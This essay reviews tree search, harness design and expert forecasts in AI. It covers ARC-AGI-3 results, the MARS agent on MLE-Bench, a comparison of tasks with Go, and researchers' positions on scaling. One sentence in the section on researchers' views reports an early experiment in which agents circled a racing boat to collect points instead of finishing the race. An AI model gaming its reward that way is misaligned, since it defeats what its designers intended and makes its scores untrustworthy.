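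OpenAI had found a similar effect with its previous model in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed the history. Sol also wrote only about a sixth as much text. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. It had also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models deserve higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its explanation.

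A widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent changes both the model and the harness. On the Standard harness, switching from Sol to Astra raises the score from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, about 55 points. If the better harness had also added 25 points to Sol's score on these games, as it did on the public ones, Sol would have scored about 33 percent, and the new model would account for 67 points. The new model is the larger factor either way, but the size of its contribution depends on which change is counted first, as in the chess example with old and new computers.

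The Provider Adapter harness adds memory, not search, so its success isn't evidence for tree search. Better evidence comes from another test, in which Astra could write and run code. Astra wrote its own parsers for the game board, models of the game's state, search algorithms and planners. In a maze game with guards, it began with a route-finding program. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened.

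Astra, a general model, built both the world model and the search itself, for a game it had never seen. This resembles the code world models of Lehrach and colleagues, but Astra had to infer the rules by playing instead of translating written ones. It also fits Sutton's advice to build systems that can make their own discoveries. A much smaller open language model from Tufa Labs, which won ARC Prize's first milestone award for ARC-AGI-3, works in a similar way, playing by writing and running Python.

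Astra may do something similar without a code tool. With the Standard harness, its notes record objects, rules and planned moves in its own compact notation. The testers can't see the reasoning behind those notes, so they can't tell whether Astra compares alternative futures or recognises what to do. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, which makes them much easier to put into a program than most situations outside games.

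### Tree search over experiments

Automated research tests whether a harness stays useful as the model inside it improves. In *MARS*, Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) built an agent for machine-learning competitions. It has 24 hours and one GPU to write and train a program that makes predictions from a given dataset. They tested it on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, which awards medals by comparing results with those of the human entrants.

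Each node in MARS's search tree is a complete piece of software. From there, the language model can improve the software or repair it, and at the root it can draft something new. MARS has no learned value function. It runs each program, measures its accuracy on validation data, which the program didn't train on, and gives it the reward

R = G · (t/L)^(−0.07)

where G is the result on a scale from 0 for the worst so far to 1 for the best, t is the running time and L is the time limit. A program that takes four times as long needs a G about 10 percent higher to earn the same reward.

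Chen and colleagues ran MARS and two earlier agents on the same hardware, with two generations of Gemini. The table shows how often each agent won a medal.

| Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% |

The newer model adds 13.4 points to AIRA-dojo and 12.9 to MARS. Replacing AIRA-dojo with MARS adds 18.7 points with the older model and 18.2 with the newer one. The two gains are almost independent, since the better harness's advantage shrank by only 0.5 points when the model improved. MARS with the older model also beat both earlier agents with the newer model. This comparison covers only one change of model, but the ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath results include no such comparison.

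MARS had the same amount of time as its rivals, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it cost $60.50 per competition, against $39.00 for AIRA-dojo. A version limited to four hours cost $9.60 and still won medals in 28.4 percent of attempts, slightly more than AIRA-dojo did in 24 hours, so the extra spending doesn't explain all of MARS's advantage.

Tree search accounts for only part of MARS's performance. In ablations on the 22 easiest competitions, Chen and colleagues found that MARS did better with its tree search than with a greedy search that always continues from the best program so far. MARS also has a memory. After each experiment, it compares the new program with the best earlier one and records a lesson about what made the difference. Removing this memory caused a drastic drop in performance. Splitting the software into separate modules also helped.

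The MARS paper also compares MARS with an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search that ignores running time. With the penalty for running time, 19.5 percent of the programs MARS tried improved on the best so far, against 16.1 percent without it. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

Sixty-three percent of the lessons that MARS used to improve its programs came from a different branch of the tree. An ordinary tree search passes only values back up the path, so those lessons would not have reached other branches. The ablation of *Empirical-MCTS* on mathematics problems also favoured memory over plain tree search. In both systems, tree search seems to have been most useful when combined with a written memory. AlphaZero didn't need one because its network stored what the search had found.

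### Which tasks resemble Go

How well AlphaZero's method works on a harder task depends on what the task provides. Search requires rules or a simulator to predict the results of actions, a way to return to an earlier position, and few enough plausible actions to compare. Learning a value function requires many attempts with known results, so there must be an easy way to check whether an attempt succeeded.

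| Task | Rules or simulator | Cheap check of success | Attempts can be reset | Manageable actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at most 362 |
| Proofs in Lean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlimited text, but sampling works |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | The player must infer them | Yes | Yes in a simulation, but every real action counts | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Candidate rules can run as code | Partly: a rule may fit the examples and still be wrong | Yes | No fixed list |
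| Machine-learning competitions | Running the program | Reliable but slow | Yes | Unlimited code, in a few types of step |
| Mathematics in ordinary language | No | For final answers, not for proofs | Yes | No fixed list |
| Household robotics | Imperfect | Often not | Slowly, and some damage is permanent | Many, but sampling helps |
| Choosing a research question | No | No | Rarely | No fixed list |

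Proof in Lean is the task most like Go, and AlphaProof could keep most of AlphaZero's design. Hubert and colleagues list other successes of the AlphaZero family on tasks with the same advantages, including finding faster algorithms for sorting and matrix multiplication. A computer can quickly check and time a sorting program. Ordinary mathematical reasoning lacks Lean's check on each step, which helps explain why DeepSeek's tree search stalled.

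An agent can run far fewer trials in a machine-learning competition than in Go. If each training run takes an hour, it can test at most 24 programs in a day, while MuZero ran 800 simulations for a single move in Go. With so few trials, the language model has to propose good ideas from the start, and a better rule for choosing between branches has limited benefit.

Developers can sometimes make a task more like Go by building what it lacks. Google DeepMind did this for mathematics by translating millions of problems into Lean, and SVA did it for robots by using a resettable simulator. This shifts work from search to preparation. The translation for AlphaProof took 100,000 TPU-days. Astra's programs for ARC-AGI-3 suggest that general models can take over some of this preparation, but the models still need regular rules and clear feedback. Households and business negotiations have much less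 of both.

AI systems have further to go in research, because its goals are also uncertain. Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaProof works within a fixed library of known concepts, while research mathematics also requires inventing new ones. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the theorem was worth proving. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that MLE-Bench leaves out much of AI research, including the invention of new algorithms. Its Kaggle competitions come with a question, a dataset and a measure of success, which researchers usually have to choose themselves.

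## Expert judgement and graded predictions

Nobody has run good experiments on the tasks least like Go, such as keeping house or choosing a research question, so claims about what will solve them rest largely on expert judgement. That judgement is weak evidence because it tends to follow the latest results and many of the experts have a financial or professional stake in the answer. In December 2024, Willison (2024) summarised an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl on how quickly the prevailing view had changed. A year earlier, more data, parameters and training time had seemed to be the key to progress. After nearly two years without a convincing leap beyond GPT-4, the dominant view was that this kind of scaling had stopped working and that inference compute would replace it. By 2026, Transformer reported that scaling still worked and that there was little hard evidence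 it would soon stop.

Predictions with a number and a date are more useful because anyone can check them later, but a handful of them isn't enough to judge how good a forecaster is.

### The EfficientZero forecasts

The essay *EfficientZero* ends with three forecasts, which its author graded about a year later.

| Forecast in late 2021 | Author's grade in early 2023 | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
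| Sample efficiency improves by at least 25% after about six months and 100% after two years | Wrong | Wrong on the public record |
| Within one to four years, research moves from single games to many tasks | Right | Right |
| Large gains are possible without major conceptual breakthroughs | Subjective, but still supported | Probably right, but too vague to grade firmly |

A 100 percent gain in sample efficiency would mean reaching EfficientZero's scores with about one hour of play per game instead of two. The author marked this forecast wrong before the two years were over, and the remaining months didn't change that result. BBF only roughly matched EfficientZero in 2023, and EfficientZero V2 came out in 2024, after the deadline. The forecast also allowed for progress "in private if not in public", which outsiders can't check.

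The author had reasoned that because one paper found three useful improvements, each a small step from earlier work, many more must be within easy reach. But a record-setting paper is a biased sample, because researchers rarely publish changes that fail. This problem soon affected one of the author's predictions. The author expected an immediate gain from replacing EfficientZero's consistency loss with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell the true next state from false ones. A researcher who had worked on SPR replied that the SPR paper already included an ablation testing this on Atari, and the author withdrew the prediction.

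The essay also argued that progress on Atari would eventually have to slow. EfficientZero was roughly 500 times as sample-efficient as DQN had been six years earlier. Another 500-fold gain would leave about 14 seconds of play per game, which is often too little to discover the rules. Researchers would therefore have to turn to larger tasks.

In 2023 the author cited DreamerV3 and Gato, a DeepMind network trained on many different tasks, but admitted that proper evidence would require a literature review. Later work on Minecraft, household robots and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 strengthens the case. The author also expected MuZero to have trouble with multiple tasks, as the theory of value equivalence implies.

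In the same comments, the SPR researcher made the more specific forecast that future agents would start from general pretrained networks and need only a tiny amount of training on the task itself. The pretrained starting point describes R1, V-JEPA 2 and PriorZero well. V-JEPA 2's 62 hours of robot video also fit the forecast of little task training, but the 100,000 GPU-hours that Khatri and colleagues used for a single reinforcement-learning run on a language model do not.

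The third forecast is hard to grade because the author didn't define a conceptual breakthrough. R1-Zero's gains on AIME came from old ideas, such as sampling answers and checking them, so the forecast was right if using those ideas doesn't count as a breakthrough. Someone who considers reinforcement learning on pretrained language models a breakthrough could judge it wrong. The author also expected EfficientZero's own methods to work well in larger video games, but the largest gains came from language models trained without tree search.

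### Would planning soon help language models?

A reader of the essay asked in the comments how its methods might apply to language models like GPT-3. One reply proposed using the language model as the world model, training a value function on people's ratings of text, and running MCTS over possible continuations. A commenter guessed that EfficientZero simulated about a million steps for each real one. At GPT-3's price of 8 cents per thousand tokens, that much search would cost $80 per token. The guess was far too high for search alone, since MuZero used 50 simulations per move on Atari. At the same price, 50 simulations would cost 0.4 cents per token, or $40 for a 10,000-token solution.

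Another commenter asked whether anyone would train a large language model with MCTS or other planning in the next three years, and whether the results would be exciting. The person who replied said language models could already plan, if generating 20 or 100 answers and ranking them counts as planning, but was less sure that more advanced methods would add much. They argued that searching for the most probable text tends to end in endless repetition, and that planning in games has rapidly diminishing returns compared with a better network. They thought that sampling answers, criticising them and training on the best "may get you most of the gains already".

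The three-year deadline passed in late 2024. That September, *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) still said that search "has not yet proven its value" for language models. But AlphaProof had reached its silver-medal score that summer, so planning produced an exciting result before the deadline, at least in formal mathematics.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, is a less certain case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* called it a working example of search over informal reasoning and speculated that OpenAI was applying search or backtracking to the text as o1 wrote it. R1 later achieved similar results without tree search, so o1's results don't require that explanation.

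The claim about sampling and ranking was right about tree search in ordinary text, where plain MCTS only tied with repeated sampling in Lu and colleagues' ablation, but it understated the gains from other methods. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* introduced PlanSearch, which searches over natural-language ideas for solving a programming problem before writing any code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single attempt solved 40.3 percent of the problems in the LiveCodeBench test. At least one of 200 ordinary samples was correct on 55.6 percent, and at least one of 200 PlanSearch attempts on 77.0 percent, so plain sampling captured only about two-fifths of the total gain. Both figures for 200 attempts assume a perfect way of picking out the correct program.

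The reply's larger omission was that it did not predict how much longer chains of reasoning would become, as in R1. But it described the training loop quite well. It mentioned training on the best samples, which is close to how DeepSeek produced R1.

### McLaughlin on search

Aidan McLaughlin's essay *AI Search* (2024), subtitled "The Bitter-er Lesson", predicted that giving language models search "might upend Scaling Laws and change AI's trajectory". McLaughlin had worked on Leela Chess Zero, whose developers noticed in 2018 that larger networks consistently played better. Leela overtook Stockfish in 2019. The team then trained its largest network yet for the next world championship but lost to Stockfish. McLaughlin attributes the loss to Stockfish having better search.

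That explanation is incomplete. According to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (Breunig, 2025), Stockfish already had a clever search when it lost in 2019, but its hand-written rules for judging positions held it back. Its developers then adopted Leela's deep-learning techniques and trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest. A small network takes little time per position, so Stockfish could still examine a great many positions. Stockfish's return to the top is therefore better evidence for combining search with learned values than for search alone.

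Breunig suggested in August 2025 that small specialised programs might do the same on AI benchmarks. His example was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter network that reportedly scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, though nobody had yet verified the score. A year later, large general models held the top results on ARC-AGI-2, so the pattern has not yet appeared there.

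In a side note, *Search vs Training*, McLaughlin claims more modestly that larger networks may be a more efficient use of resources in general, but they take a long time to train, while search can improve results in a narrow field immediately. OpenAI's reasoning models support this claim. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that o1's accuracy on AIME rose at a constant rate with the logarithm of inference compute. This relationship is itself a scaling law, so scaling laws still apply. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, for example, 30 more points require 1,000 times the compute. Users can get better answers without waiting for a larger model, but the cost rises steeply. OpenAI reportedly spent about $30,000 per task on o3's breakthrough score on ARC-AGI-1.

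By November 2024, McLaughlin doubted that scaling up o1's method would lead to general intelligence, because reinforcement learning works best where rewards are clear and frequent, and in most fields they are neither. He said OpenAI's reasoning team agreed this was a problem but expected more reinforcement learning to solve it. In January 2025 he announced that he had joined OpenAI. He may have changed his mind or just wanted the job, so the move isn't evidence for either view.

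### Where researchers stand now

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thinks the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he expected value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, because a system could recognise that an approach was failing before finishing a long attempt. He also thought the same results were possible without them, only more slowly. If so, a value function would mainly speed up training without raising the performance it can reach. DeepSeek's failed attempts show that training a good value function for text is hard, which is compatible with Sutskever's view that the field needs more research.

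Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He wants systems that predict the world in a compressed form, as V-JEPA 2 does, and learn from the consequences of their own actions. Advocates of this approach suspect that language models are unreliable on long tasks because they model cause and effect poorly. A better world model could help an agent break a goal such as entering a new market into progressively smaller steps. The evidence so far comes from short physical tasks, for which people supplied the intermediate goals.

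David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement-learning research until 2026, is betting on systems that learn entirely from experience, without imitating people. AlphaZero is his best evidence. Its chess skills don't transfer to other fields, but its learning method might. Silver doesn't claim that language models will fail, and he expects other kinds of AI to succeed without him. The main difficulty is finding a reward that matches what its designers intend. *Transformer* describes an early OpenAI experiment in which programs learned to steer a racing boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

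Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who previously built champion poker programs, emphasises inference compute. He has said that giving a poker program 20 seconds of computing time per hand helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer would have. But poker has fixed rules and a clear result. Extra inference compute hardly helped on the hardest mathematics questions in Snell and colleagues' experiment.

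Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less certain than any of them. He thinks existing techniques might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) with some innovation, but sees a roughly 50 percent chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

The case that scaling will suffice rests mainly on its record. Critics have had trouble naming tasks that remain out of reach. Yuan Cao, whose company Unreasonable Labs combines language models with symbolic reasoning, argues that a language model is like a net that always has holes, however densely it is woven. His company's system proposed a strong, flexible, light material with a structure like a butterfly's wing. When two journalists from Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though they aren't engineers. Some researchers think that a new approach may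 be necessary but that AI systems could find it.

Financial interests complicate all these opinions. LeCun's AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have each raised over $1 billion. The world-model companies World Labs and Odyssey have raised $1 billion and $310 million respectively. The founders of all four companies benefit if investors believe scaling is not enough, and the largest AI companies benefit if investors believe it is. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. But financial interest can't fully explain LeCun's view, because he argued for similar designs for decades before he had a company to fund.

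Surveys include people with less at stake, but the questions are often vague. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), most respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That answer could come from someone who expects a small change to the training method to be enough or from someone who wants to replace neural networks. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field. They also answered before the 2026 results on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. Asking when a system will pass a particular test, and by what method, would produce answers that can be graded later.

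### What each view implies for harder tasks

These positions imply different expectations about when AI will be able to do harder tasks and how much warning there will be. The table lists these implications, which not all of the researchers have stated themselves.

| View | When harder tasks fall | How predictable progress is | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | As compute and data grow | Good for average performance, poor for particular skills | Progress stalls while budgets keep growing |
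| Inference compute is the main lever | Soon where answers are easy to check, at a high initial price | Good within one type of task | Longer reasoning doesn't help on tasks without a reliable check |
| Important ideas are missing | Unknown, then perhaps quickly because the computers already exist | Poor | Existing methods master the tasks first |
| World models are essential | After developers collect enough video and robot data | Poor now, better once scaling curves exist | Systems without a separate world model handle long physical tasks just as well |
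| Learning from experience is essential | Early where good simulators exist, late elsewhere | Poor until the first success outside games | Systems that start from human data stay ahead even with good simulators |

Hassabis's even odds that a big idea is missing show why a single expected date can be misleading. Suppose that a task takes four years if no big idea is missing. If one is missing, researchers have a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, and the task takes two more years after that. (These numbers are invented.) The average wait is eight years, but the chance that the task takes seven to nine years is only about 9 percent. There is a 64 percent chance that it takes five years or less and an 8 percent chance that it takes more than twenty.
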